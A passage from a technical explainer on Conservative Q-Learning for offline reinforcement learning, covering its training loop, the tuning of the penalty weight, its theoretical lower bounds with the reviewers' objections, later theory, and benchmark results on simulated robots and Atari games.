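With this choice, the penalty concentrates on actions the policy already uses. If the previous policy gave the low, middle and high doses 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, the high dose would have a probability of 0.21 under $\mu$ instead of 0.94. An overrated action that the policy rarely chooses is penalized less, and one that it never chooses is not penalized at all. But CQL($\rho$) is easier to estimate when actions have many dimensions. It trained more stably on a simulated 24-joint hand, though it did worse on three simulated walking robots.

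### The training loop

Either version fits into an existing algorithm with about 20 extra lines of code. In outline:

```
initialise the critic Q, a slow copy Q_slow and, for actor-critic, the actor π
repeat:
  1. draw a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s') from the dataset
  2. y       = r + γ · (estimated value of s' under Q_slow)
  3. bellman = ½ · average of (Q(s,a) − y)²
  4. penalty = average of [ logsumexp(Q(s,·)) − Q(s,a) ]
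  5. change Q to reduce  bellman + α · penalty
  6. actor-critic only: draw ã from π and
     change π to increase the average of  Q(s,ã) − log π(ã|s)
  7. move Q_slow towards Q
```

Only line 4 and the second term in line 5 are new.

For recorded play of Atari games, where actions are discrete, Kumar and colleagues built on QR-DQN, a Q-learning algorithm whose network predicts a set of quantiles of the future return for each action. The average of the quantiles serves as the Q-value. The game controller has few possible actions, so the network outputs values for all of them at once. Line 2 takes the highest value in the next state, and line 4 computes the log-sum-exp exactly with a standard library function. There is no actor, so the loop skips line 6. QR-DQN replaces the squared error in line 3 with its own loss for fitting quantiles, so a given $\alpha$ does not have quite the same effect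 as in Equation 3.

The discrete version is also the simplest to apply elsewhere. Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization*, used it to adjust when a mobile network hands a moving phone from one cell to the next. The program can raise an offset by one decibel, lower it by one decibel, or leave it unchanged. They added the penalty to Double DQN, a variant of Q-learning that chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another. With three actions, the entropy of the data is at most $\log 3$, so the floor under the penalty is no higher than 1.10.

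**Continuous actions.** A robot's motor commands can take any value in a range, which turns the sum over actions into an integral that no program can compute exactly. For these tasks the base algorithm is the actor-critic method SAC. Line 2 uses an action drawn from the actor, and line 4 estimates the integral by importance sampling. At each state, the program draws $N=10$ actions uniformly from the whole range and another 10 from the current policy, and computes

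$$\log\left(\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{a_i\sim\text{Unif}}\frac{\exp Q(s,a_i)}{\text{Unif}(a_i)}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{a_i\sim\pi}\frac{\exp Q(s,a_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s)}\right).$$

Dividing by the density corrects for how often each source samples an action. Without this correction, actions that the policy samples often would count too much. The uniform samples cover parts of the action range that the policy rarely samples, including the edges, where overestimates tend to be concentrated, while the policy's samples cover the region where the actor has found high values.

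The estimate gets worse quickly as the number of action dimensions grows. Suppose each dimension runs from −1 to 1, and the policy spreads its samples evenly over a tenth of that range in each. In $d$ dimensions, a uniform sample then gets $10^d$ times the weight of a policy sample with the same Q-value. To get equal weight, a policy sample needs a Q-value 6.9 higher with three joints and 55 higher with 24. With 24 joints, the policy's own actions would therefore barely affect the estimate unless the critic greatly overrated them. Ten uniform samples are also very unlikely to land near any particular peak in 24 dimensions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the weaker results of CQL($\mathcal{H}$) on the hand to the variance of these weights. Taking the logarithm of a noisy average also biases the estimate downward.

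Sampling also takes time, since the critic has to evaluate 20 extra actions for every state in the batch. *CQL*, a documentation page for the open-source reinforcement learning library DI-engine, warns that the log-sum-exp takes much of the running time.

The actor's step in line 6 is the usual SAC update. As printed, its best possible policy is the softmax of the Q-values, the same distribution that the penalty pulls towards $\beta$. With a very large $\alpha$, the actor would therefore copy the data.

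The actor needs a lower learning rate than usual. The penalty acts on the softmax of the current Q-values, and the lower bound Kumar and colleagues prove for this version assumes the actor's policy stays close to that softmax. They tried actor learning rates of $3\times10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$ and settled on the lowest, a tenth of the critic's rate. The middle rate seemed better on a few datasets but did badly on human demonstrations. For the critic, they found no significant difference between $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$.

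In line 2, the program can draw ten actions from the policy in the next state and use the highest value among them, instead of the average value of the policy's actions. This worked better than the standard target in a simulated kitchen and in mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross.

### Choosing α, or a budget for the penalty

The simplest option is to fix $\alpha$ before training. The other option, which the paper calls CQL-Lagrange, fixes a budget $\tau$ for the penalty and lets $\alpha$ adjust. Writing $P(Q)$ for the average penalty, the problem becomes

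$$\min_Q\,\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;\alpha\left(P(Q)-\tau\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is $P(Q)-\tau$. After each critic update, the program raises $\alpha$ if the penalty is above $\tau$ and lowers it if the penalty is below $\tau$, but never below zero. A smaller $\tau$ therefore makes the method more conservative.

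In the three-dose example, a budget of 1.11 leads to $\alpha=1$, which ranks the low dose first. A budget of 2 leads to an $\alpha$ of about 0.18. The high dose then has a value of 6.76 and still ranks first, so a budget that sounds strict may have very little effect. A budget below 0.90 cannot be met, and $\alpha$ would grow throughout training.

Kumar and colleagues used these settings:

| Data | Setting |
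|---|---|
| Atari, first 20% of a learning agent's experience | $\alpha=0.5$ |
| Atari, 10% of the experience | $\alpha=1$ |
| Atari, 1% of the experience | $\alpha=4$ |
| Simulated walking robots | $\tau=10$ |
| Simulated kitchen and 24-joint hand | $\tau=5$ |
| Fixed weight, for comparison with the budget version | $\alpha=5$ |

The Atari weights rise as the data shrink. This agrees with the theory, because the penalty has to outweigh more sampling error when there is less data. On the continuous tasks, the budget version did better than the fixed $\alpha$ of 5, with the largest gains in the mazes. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, also tunes $\alpha$ dynamically in related methods for agents that have to handle new tasks without practice.

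The budget $\tau$ has to be chosen carefully, however. Kumar and colleagues tried 2, 5 and 10. With $\tau=2$, they saw severe underestimation in every domain, and sometimes $\alpha$ climbed into the millions and Q-values fell to around $-10^6$. With $\tau=10$, Q-values diverged to more than $10^6$ in a number of cases on the kitchen and hand data, which come from human demonstrations.

The floor under the penalty may explain the first failure, though probably only in part. If the entropy of the recorded actions is above 2, no critic can meet a budget of 2 and $\alpha$ keeps rising. But the entropy of continuous actions can be negative, and strongly so for a nearly deterministic expert, which would leave plenty of room under a budget of 2. In such cases the network may be the obstacle, because the critic would need a sharp peak at each recorded action to bring the penalty down that far, and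 a smooth function may be unable to form one. The implementation can also matter. Code that leaves out the factor $1/2N$ in the sampled estimate computes the same gradient for the critic, but its penalty is higher by $\log 20$, or about 3, so a budget of 2 in that code is equivalent to a budget of about −1 with the factor included.

The penalty doesn't directly affect the level of the values, so the fall to $-10^6$ must have come through the targets. With $\alpha$ at a million, a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 between the policy and the data lowers the policy's average value by 10,000 at each backup. Over an endless task with $\gamma=0.99$, these reductions add up to a million.

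A similar mechanism may explain the upward divergence at $\tau=10$. While the penalty is below the threshold $\tau$, $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, leaving ordinary Q-learning, which tends to diverge. If all the values in a state then rise together, the differences between them may stay small, in which case the penalty would remain below $\tau$ and $\alpha$ would not increase.

Kumar and colleagues chose among these budgets without online trials, by looking at the predicted Q-values of the recorded actions. This check rules out settings that make the values explode, but it cannot rank two settings that both look stable. The researchers also had no good way to decide when to stop training, and trained for a million steps on all the continuous tasks.

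### Tuning without online trials

*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) develops this kind of check into a procedure. The procedure tracks the average Q-value of the recorded actions, the Bellman error and the penalty during training to detect two patterns.

| Average Q-value of recorded actions | Bellman error and penalty | Diagnosis | First remedy | If that fails |
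|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls | Low | Overfitting | Regularise the critic | Lower $\alpha$ |
| Does not fall | At least one is high | Underfitting | Use a more expressive network | Raise $\alpha$ |

When a run overfits, the workflow recommends deploying the policy saved at the peak of the average Q-value.

The reason for using the peak follows from how the average changes. In a table, the penalty cancels out of the average over recorded actions, which leaves

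$$\text{new average}=\text{average reward}+\gamma\times\text{average of the highest Q-value in the next state}.$$

If the average falls, the highest values in the next states must have fallen. This happens when the penalty lowers the values of actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain. The recorded actions then have the highest values, and the policy returns towards copying them. Kumar and colleagues prove, for tables with a greedy policy and rewards of 0 or 1, that the average cannot fall while it is below the average return in the data. So when a fall begins, the critic already estimates a higher return for some policy than the recorded behaviour earned. This argument applies only if the penalty is low, because with a high penalty, a large average may reflect overestimated actions outside the data.

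To detect underfitting, the workflow has to judge whether an error is high. One test is to retrain with a more expressive network and see whether the errors shrink. Another is to multiply the Bellman error by the effective length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and compare the result with the range of possible values. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to place up to 35 different objects in a tray. Bellman errors of 1 to 2 and an effective length of 30 steps implied Q-value errors of 30 to 60. True values on that task can differ by at most 30, so the critic was clearly underfitting.

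The rule is to raise $\alpha$ until the penalty drops below zero. This can work with continuous actions, like those in the robot experiments, because the entropy of the recorded actions can be negative. With discrete actions, the exact penalty can never be negative, since the log-sum-exp is at least as large as the highest Q-value. Following the rule on an Atari game would therefore mean raising $\alpha$ forever. A more sensible target there is a penalty close to the entropy of the recorded actions, although reaching it exactly would mean pure imitation.

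Tests on real robots support the diagnoses. One arm was trained to put a lid on a pot and to open a drawer, using 100 recorded attempts at each. Standard CQL failed all 12 trials of each task. The average Q-value had not fallen and the Bellman error was high, and the workflow's remedy for that combination is a larger policy network. With nine convolutional layers instead of three, the arm succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer.

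A second arm learned to pick up an object and place it on a tray from 200 attempts by a scripted controller that succeeded 35% of the time. The average Q-value rose and then fell. The policy saved just after the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, and three later policies succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. Adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much detail about the state the critic can use, kept the average stable, and the last three policies then succeeded in 8, 7 and 7 of 9 trials. Nine trials are too few to distinguish 7 successes from 4 with any confidence, but the decline in the first run and its absence in the second fit the diagnosis.

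These robot runs all used $\alpha=1$, a default from earlier work that needed no adjustment on any of the tasks. They therefore test the advice on network size and when to stop training much more than the advice on $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues call their guidelines heuristic and expect $\alpha$ to need tuning mainly when the data are very diverse or come from a narrow expert policy.

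## What has been proved, and under which assumptions

Kumar and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\tau$ by experiment, but also proved how large $\alpha$ must be to keep learned values below the true ones. Most of the proofs use a simpler setting than the experiments do: a table holds the Q-values, the policy being evaluated stays fixed, and every action appears at least occasionally in the data for every recorded state.

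### Lower bounds for a fixed policy

Theorem 3.1 applies to Equation 1, which only lowers values. If $\alpha$ is large enough, every learned Q-value is, with high probability, at or below the policy's true Q-value. Kumar and colleagues write this as

$$\hat Q^\pi\le Q^\pi-\alpha\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{\mu}{\beta}+(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}},$$

for every action in every recorded state. Here $\hat Q^\pi$ is the learned value, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and $n$ is the number of records of that action in that state. The term with $C$ allows for sampling error. If the few patients who got a high dose happened to recover well, their average is too high, and the targets inherit the error. $C$ depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are and on the accepted probability that the bound fails.

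The matrix $P^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next under $\pi$. Its inverse expands into a sum over future steps,

$$(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}=I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\dots,$$

so each value falls by the penalty at the current step plus the discounted penalties at all later steps.

Theorem 3.2 applies to Equation 2, which also raises the values of recorded actions. It no longer bounds each Q-value. If $\mu$ equals the policy, it bounds the policy's average value in each state, and does so more tightly:

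$$\hat V^\pi\le V^\pi-\alpha\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}D_{\text{CQL}}+(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}}.$$

$V^\pi$ is the average of the Q-values under the policy, and $D_{\text{CQL}}$ is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data. Without sampling error, both theorems hold for any positive $\alpha$.

In the three-dose example, $D_{\text{CQL}}$ was 1.867. If the policy departs from the data by that much in every state, we multiply this value by the sum of the powers of $\gamma$, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\alpha=1$, the total reduction in the policy's value is therefore $1.867/(1-\gamma)$.

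| $\gamma$ | Equation 1 | Equation 2 | Highest possible value if no reward exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.867 | 1.867 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 28.67 | 18.67 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 286.7 | 186.7 | 100 |

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) equates the gap between CQL's value and the true value with the divergence. This is the gap after a single update with $\alpha=1$. Over a long task it can be a hundred times larger, but only states where the policy departs from the data add to it. If a policy differs from the doctors' in one state and visits that state once, CQL lowers its value by at most 1.867.

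### How large α has to be

For Theorem 3.2 to guarantee a lower bound, the penalty in each state has to outweigh the worst sampling error. The appendix of the paper gives the condition

$$\alpha\ge\max_{s,a}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s,a)}}\cdot\max_s\frac{1}{D_{\text{CQL}}(s)}.$$

The version of the threshold in the main text uses the number of records for the state, regardless of action, so it can be too low if the policy favours an action that is rare among those records.

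Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, $C$ is 1, and every state has 100 records, 10 of them for the high dose. The threshold is then about 17, and the penalty lowers the policy's estimated value by about 3,160 in total. But no policy can have a value below −100 in this problem, so −100 is a far tighter lower bound, available without any data. With 10,000 records of the high dose in every state, the threshold falls to 0.54 and the total reduction to 100.

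The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the worst error in every state at once, whereas real errors partly cancel. The theorem explains why a smaller $\alpha$ is enough for a larger dataset, but it is a poor guide to choosing the value of $\alpha$.

### When the policy changes during training

Theorem 3.3 covers the log-sum-exp version, in which the penalty follows the softmax of the current Q-values while the actor may lag behind. Its condition is that the penalty's reduction must exceed any overestimate caused by this mismatch. Let $\sigma$ be the softmax policy, and let $\varepsilon$ bound the total variation distance between $\sigma$ and the actor's next policy (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions). The policy's value stays a lower bound if

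$$\sum_a\sigma\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}-1\right)\ge\varepsilon\,\max_a\frac{\sigma}{\beta}.$$

This result does not account for sampling error. With the corrected values from the three-dose example, the condition holds for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.23 at $\alpha=1$, but only up to about 0.04 at $\alpha=5$. A stronger penalty brings the softmax closer to the data, which leaves a smaller reduction to offset the actor's lag.

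Sampling error causes a related problem. In the reviews NeurIPS published with Kumar and colleagues' paper, the third reviewer pointed out that the required $\alpha$ depends on the policy and becomes infinite if the policy equals $\beta$. This matters little when evaluating a single fixed policy, but CQL also optimises the policy, and every change to the policy changes the required $\alpha$.

This can be serious in the three-dose example, where the true values are 5, 4 and 3 but chance gives the high dose a recorded average of 8. For the fixed policy in the earlier example, any $\alpha$ above 1.34 gives a lower bound. Now suppose the actor adjusts its policy until every dose it uses has the same corrected value.

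| $\alpha$ used | Share of high dose | Estimated value | True value | $\alpha$ needed for this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5.00 | 4.20 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 5.00 | 4.43 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 11.5% | 5.00 | 4.49 | 192 |

The threshold is always higher than the $\alpha$ in use. The penalty never changes the doctors' average, which is estimated at 5.0 because of the lucky records, although its true value is 4.5. As $\alpha$ grows, the policy approaches the doctors' and takes on the same overestimate of 0.5. The policy still improves, so the failure of the lower bound does little harm here.

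The reviewer noted that the authors' reply had not addressed this point. The appendix does suggest choosing $\alpha$ for the worst case by capping the Q-values. The threshold then no longer depends on the current Q-values, but it still has $D_{\text{CQL}}$ in the denominator.

Theorem D.3 concerns which actions' values to raise. As described earlier, raising values under any distribution $\nu$ other than $\beta$ lets the penalty increase some policy's average value. The published version by Kumar and colleagues makes an exception when the Bellman error is also weighted by $\nu$. In the tabular case, the correction is then $-\alpha(\mu/\nu-1)$, and by the same algebra as before, the policy's average value cannot rise. But the dataset contains samples from $\beta$, so the records must be reweighted, which is unreliable for actions that are likely under $\nu$ but rare in the data.

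### Two other objections from the reviewers

The first reviewer objected that a lower bound is not enough to make the estimates useful. If all rewards are positive, an estimate of zero for every action satisfies Theorems 3.1 to 3.3 but doesn't help in choosing between actions. The same reviewer thought the required $\alpha$ was so large that the theorems might be of no practical use. The third reviewer also objected that nothing guaranteed the learned policy would improve on the policy that collected the data. Theorem 3.6, added in response, gives such a guarantee. Both reviewers raised their scores to 6, but said they could not check all the promised changes.

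Several reviewers also noticed a division by zero for actions with no records. The published paper rules this out by assumption. The second reviewer pointed out that the assumption always fails with continuous actions, because a finite dataset cannot contain every possible motor command. The theorems for the tabular case therefore do not strictly apply to any of the robot experiments.

### Safe policy improvement

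The guarantee starts from the empirical model, $\hat M$. This is the decision problem in which rewards and transitions have exactly the averages and frequencies found in the data. Theorem 3.5 identifies the policy with the highest value under Equation 2 as the one that maximises return in this model minus a charge for departing from the data:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\hat M)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{\hat M}}\left[D_{\text{CQL}}(\pi,\beta)(s)\right].$$

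$J$ is the expected discounted return, and $d^{\pi}_{\hat M}$ describes how often the policy visits each state in the model. The result follows because the fixed point of Equation 2 satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation in $\hat M$ with the altered reward $r-\alpha(\pi/\beta-1)$.

The theorem's maximisation recalculates the penalty for every candidate policy, whereas the actor in the training loop treats the current Q-values as fixed. Even with three doses, the resulting policies differ at $\alpha=1$. The theorem's policy gives the low, middle and high doses 60%, 15% and 25% of the time, while the actor settles at 60%, 0% and 40%. The theorem therefore describes the best policy for a well-defined objective, but the algorithm may not reach that policy.

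Theorem 3.6 compares $\pi^*$ with the behaviour policy in the real problem, $M$. With high probability, its return is worse by at most $\zeta$ (a different quantity from the error $\zeta_k$ in the earlier inequality):

$$J(\pi^*,M)\ge J(\beta,M)-\zeta.$$

Researchers call this a $\zeta$-safe policy improvement. "Safe" refers to the risk of losing reward compared with the old policy, not to a separate cost or a limit on one. "Improvement" can also mislead, since the theorem guarantees a gain only if $\zeta$ is negative.

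The number $\zeta$ is a sampling error minus a gain:

$$\zeta=2\left(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}_{\hat M}}\left[\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,(D_{\text{CQL}}(s)+1)}{n(s)}}\right]-\left(J(\pi^*,\hat M)-J(\beta,\hat M)\right).$$

The sampling error measures how far returns in the model may differ from real returns. The constant $C_r$ covers errors in the average rewards, which can add up over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. $C_T$ covers errors in the transition frequencies. These have a larger effect because a wrong next state can change all the reward that follows, and this can happen at every step, so $1-\gamma$ appears squared. The error also grows with the number of actions, $|A|$, and with the policy's distance from the data. It shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of records of state $s$. The factor of 2 is there because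 the model's returns can be wrong for both policies.

The gain is the learned policy's return minus the behaviour policy's return, both measured in the model. It is at least $\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}$ times the average divergence between the two policies. This lower bound is the penalty on $\pi^*$. Because $\pi^*$ maximises return minus penalty, and the behaviour policy's penalty is zero, the extra return of $\pi^*$ must be at least as large as its penalty.

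A guaranteed improvement can require a lot of data. With $\gamma=0.99$, three actions, rewards no larger than 1 and both constants set to 1, the sampling error is at least $34{,}600/\sqrt{n}$. The gain cannot exceed 200, the full range of possible returns. If all states have the same number of records, $\zeta$ can therefore be negative only with more than 30,000 records per state. For $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold is 300.

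Some of this comes from the method of proof. If $\pi^*$ equals the behaviour policy, the real difference between them is zero, but $\zeta$ is still positive because the proof adds the two policies' errors instead of cancelling them. The objection about an estimate of zero does not apply to the theorem, which concerns the policy and not only its estimated value. But for modest datasets, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than that of copying the behaviour policy, which loses nothing in expected return if the copy is exact.

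### From tables to networks

Theorem D.1 replaces the table with a linear function, in which each Q-value is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action. It assumes that the data determine the weights uniquely, and it ignores sampling error. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's value, averaged over the states in the data, is at or below the value an exact table would give. The penalty must outweigh any overestimate that arises because the linear function cannot fit the targets. If the function can fit them exactly, Kumar and colleagues conclude that any positive $\alpha$ is enough.

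This conclusion holds only if the features can represent a constant, a condition the theorem omits. Suppose the critic is a straight line through zero, and the true values are 5 for one unit of the drug and 10 for two. The doctors give both doses equally often, but the policy gives one unit 75% of the time. With $\alpha=1$, Equation 2 pushes up the value of two units, which also raises the value of one unit because the line must pass through zero. The estimates become 5.1 and 10.2, so the policy's average rises from 6.25 to 6.375. With a constant term added to the line, the estimates become 4.5 and 10.5, and the average falls to 6.

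Theorem D.2 extends the argument to neural networks using the neural tangent kernel, a wide-network approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights. It considers a single gradient step on Equation 2 instead of a complete fit. The proof has the same gap, and here adding a constant term does not close it. In the example, a small step on the penalty increases the line's slope and leaves the constant unchanged, so both estimates rise.

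In practice, the many steps of training would eventually correct the estimates in this example. But the theorem does not cover a full training run with a finite network and changing targets, and Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks to future work.

### Later theory

For tables, other researchers have proved stronger results for penalties that depend on the number of records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes pessimistic value iteration, by Jin and colleagues, which subtracts an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N$ counts the records of an action in a state. Over $H$ steps, the learned policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most about

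$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_h(s_h,a_h)}}\right],$$

apart from constants and factors that depend on $H$. In this formula $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the real problem. The data need to cover only the states and actions that this policy visits, and a poorly recorded bad treatment does not matter. Theorem 3.6, by contrast, compares CQL only with the behaviour policy. CQL's correction also ignores the number of records, so with a fixed $\alpha$ it does not vanish as the data grow.

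However, pessimism cannot make up for missing data. The survey also reports a result by Zanette, who constructs problems with $H$ steps that an online learner can solve in a moderate number of attempts. An offline learner needs about $2^H$ samples to solve them, or about a million for 20 steps, unless the data cover every reachable state.

Two later papers modify CQL and prove tighter bounds. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on every Q-value that is closer to the true value than CQL's, assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses targets that combine recorded rewards over several steps with later estimates. Its lower bound applies to a mixture of the behaviour policy, with weight $\lambda$, and the learned policy, with weight $1-\lambda$.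 The paper also proves that the learned mixture performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. According to the paper, earlier conservative methods had not achieved this.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that three assumptions together are not enough when the critic is not a table. The first is that the learner's set of candidate functions includes the true optimal Q-function. The second, Bellman completeness, is that applying a Bellman backup to any candidate gives another function in the set. The third is that the data cover everything the best policy does.

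The counterexample starts with a choice between two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount $\Delta$. The better action leads through a large group of intermediate states to a final state where the recorded action is the best one. The worse action leads through another large group to a final state where the only rewarded action never appears in the data. Even with only four candidate Q-functions, the learner must determine which action leads to which final state. It can do this by detecting the difference in rewards, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records, or by finding the same intermediate state in two separate records, which takes on the order of the square root of the number of states. Since $\Delta$ can be arbitrarily small and the groups arbitrarily large, no fixed number of records is enough for every such problem.

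Liu and colleagues separate the error in estimating the Q-function from the difficulty of choosing a policy when several Q-functions remain plausible. This difficulty is limited when the best action is clearly better than the second-best, or when the objective penalises distance from a reference policy. They also use their techniques to give what they describe as the first analysis of how much data CQL needs outside the tabular case. The analysis assumes Bellman completeness, which is hard to verify for a neural network.

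## What the experiments measured

Kumar and colleagues used a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, to check whether CQL's estimates stay below the true values in a full training run with a neural network. They then compared CQL's returns with those of earlier methods.

### Predicted and true values

For each method, the experiments averaged the critic's estimate of the policy's value over the states in the dataset, then subtracted the discounted return that the policy earned in the simulator. A negative result means that the critic underestimated the policy's value.

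The "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained controller. The "mixed" dataset contains the experience that such a controller gathered while learning, and "medium-expert" combines data from a partly trained controller and an expert. The last two columns show ensembles, which train several critics and use the lowest estimate among them.

| Hopper dataset | CQL($\mathcal{H}$) | Equation 1 | BEAR | 2 critics | 20 critics |
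|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7.48 | −156.70 | +4.32 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |
| Mixed | −10.93 | −22.87 | +1,399 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| Medium-expert | −43.20 | −151.36 | +65.93 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |

Both forms of CQL underestimated the true value on all three datasets, and the log-sum-exp version did so by much less, as the theory predicts. BEAR's estimate was closer to the true value on the medium data, but it was too high. The ensembles' estimates were far off, and adding critics did not reliably help. On the medium data, four critics overestimated by 438 million and ten by 1.12 trillion. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists five later papers that still use ensembles to make value estimates more robust.

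On the medium-expert data, CQL's policy earned about 3,628 per episode. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so that is about 3.6 per step, or a discounted return of about 360 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Relative to this rough true value, CQL($\mathcal{H}$) underestimated by about 12% and Equation 1 by about 42%. BEAR's error of 1,399 on the mixed data is almost four times the 360 estimated for this much better policy.

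In the tabular setting, with the same policy and the same $\alpha$, the value estimate from Equation 1 should be lower than the estimate from Equation 2 by $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ on every dataset. The measured differences between Equation 1 and CQL($\mathcal{H}$) were 149, 12 and 108. Automatic tuning may explain some of this variation, because it can produce a different $\alpha$ for each dataset.

Theorem 3.2 gives a lower bound in every state, but the test measures only an average over states, which can be negative even if the critic overestimates in some of them. The results also come from only one robot.

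The other test of the mechanism was the comparison of random and recorded actions described earlier. In it, BEAR overrated random actions less on the medium data than on the expert data, and its returns on the medium data fluctuated but did not collapse. The expert controller was nearly deterministic and kept to a few paths, so its data contain little information about what other actions would do. Kumar and colleagues found that the problem persisted even with a million samples.

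### The returns reported in 2020

Most of the comparisons use D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets and simulated tasks. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL four times on each dataset but reported only the mean score, so readers cannot tell how much the runs varied. For the walking robots, they took the other methods' scores from the paper that introduced D4RL, which three of CQL's four authors also co-wrote.

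CQL had the highest score on 12 of the 18 walking-robot datasets. It led on eight of the nine datasets that combine several policies. It also led on four of the nine datasets from a single policy, usually by a small margin.

| Task and data | CQL($\mathcal{H}$) | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, random-expert | 91.1 | 2.7 (BRAC) |
| Hopper, random-expert | 110.5 | 11.1 (BRAC) |
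| Two-legged walker, medium | 79.2 | 81.3 (BRAC) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.0 | 111.9 (imitation) |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze, "play" | 61.2 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, "play" | 15.8 | 0 |
| Kitchen, partial | 49.8 | 33.8 (imitation) |
| 24-joint hand, pen, human data | 37.5 | 34.4 (imitation) |
| 24-joint hand, pen, cloned data | 39.2 | 56.9 (imitation) |

The random-expert results fit the argument against forcing a policy to resemble its data. Half of each dataset comes from an expert and half from random actions. Imitation copies both halves, and it scored 0.7 on the walker task. BRAC and BEAR depend on a model of this mixture, which CQL does not need. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that this difference caused the results.

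In the published table, the five other methods have exactly the same scores on the walker's medium-expert data as on its mixed data (1.9, 11.3, 10.8, −0.3 and 0.9). At least one of the two rows probably contains a copying error, so CQL's large lead on the medium-expert data, 98.7 to 11.3, may not be reliable.

The mazes test whether a method can join parts of different recorded paths into a route that reaches the goal. Other methods also managed the simplest maze, where BEAR scored 73.0 and CQL 74.0. In the medium and large mazes, the other methods all scored zero, except that BEAR scored 8.0 on one medium dataset. Only one version of CQL, CQL($\mathcal{H}$), did much better there. It scored 61.2 on a dataset where CQL($\rho$), which concentrates the penalty on actions the previous policy used, scored 4.6.

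On the simulated hand tasks, Kumar and colleagues report that CQL scored two to nine times as much as the next best offline method, but even a large ratio can correspond to a very low score. With human demonstrations of hammering, CQL scored 4.4 on a scale where the expert scores 100. They also say that only CQL improved on imitation, but in their own table for opening a door, ordinary SAC scored 3.9, compared with 0.5 for imitation and 9.9 for CQL. CQL lost most clearly to imitation on the pen task with cloned data, which mix human demonstrations with the output of a policy trained to imitate them.

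For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues used the recorded experience of an agent that had learned online. They compared CQL with QR-DQN, the algorithm it extends, and with REM, which trains on random mixtures of several value estimates.

| Game | CQL, 1% of data | Best other, 1% | CQL, 10% of data | Best other, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.3 | −6.9 | 18.5 | 15.1 |
| Breakout | 61.1 | 11.0 | 269.3 | 151.2 |
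| Q\*bert | 14,012 | 384 | 13,856 | 8,624 |
| Seaquest | 779 | 673 | 3,674 | 3,937 |
| Asterix | 592 | 387 | 156 | 189 |

With 1% of the data, CQL scored highest in all five games, and its Q\*bert score was 36 times the next best. Its lead shrank with more data, and it came second on Seaquest and Asterix. We would expect this if the penalty mainly makes up for missing records.

Oddly, CQL scored much lower on Asterix with ten times as much data. Its penalty weight $\alpha$ was also lower in that test, at 1 instead of 4. That change is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because REM has no such penalty and its score also fell, from 387 to 75.

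A third test used the first 20% of the agent's experience, which comes from its early, less skilled play. CQL generally matched or beat the other two methods. It learned stably on three of the four games shown, and on Seaquest its performance declined less steeply than QR-DQN's.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Kumar and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of CQL. They reported these results as average returns in the simulator's own units instead of D4RL scores. For the first comparison, they dropped the term that raises the values of recorded actions, which leaves the penalty of Equation 1.

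| Hopper dataset | With the raising term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1,866 | 1,028 |
| Mixed | 1,563 | 865 |
| Medium-expert | 3,628 | 3,610 |

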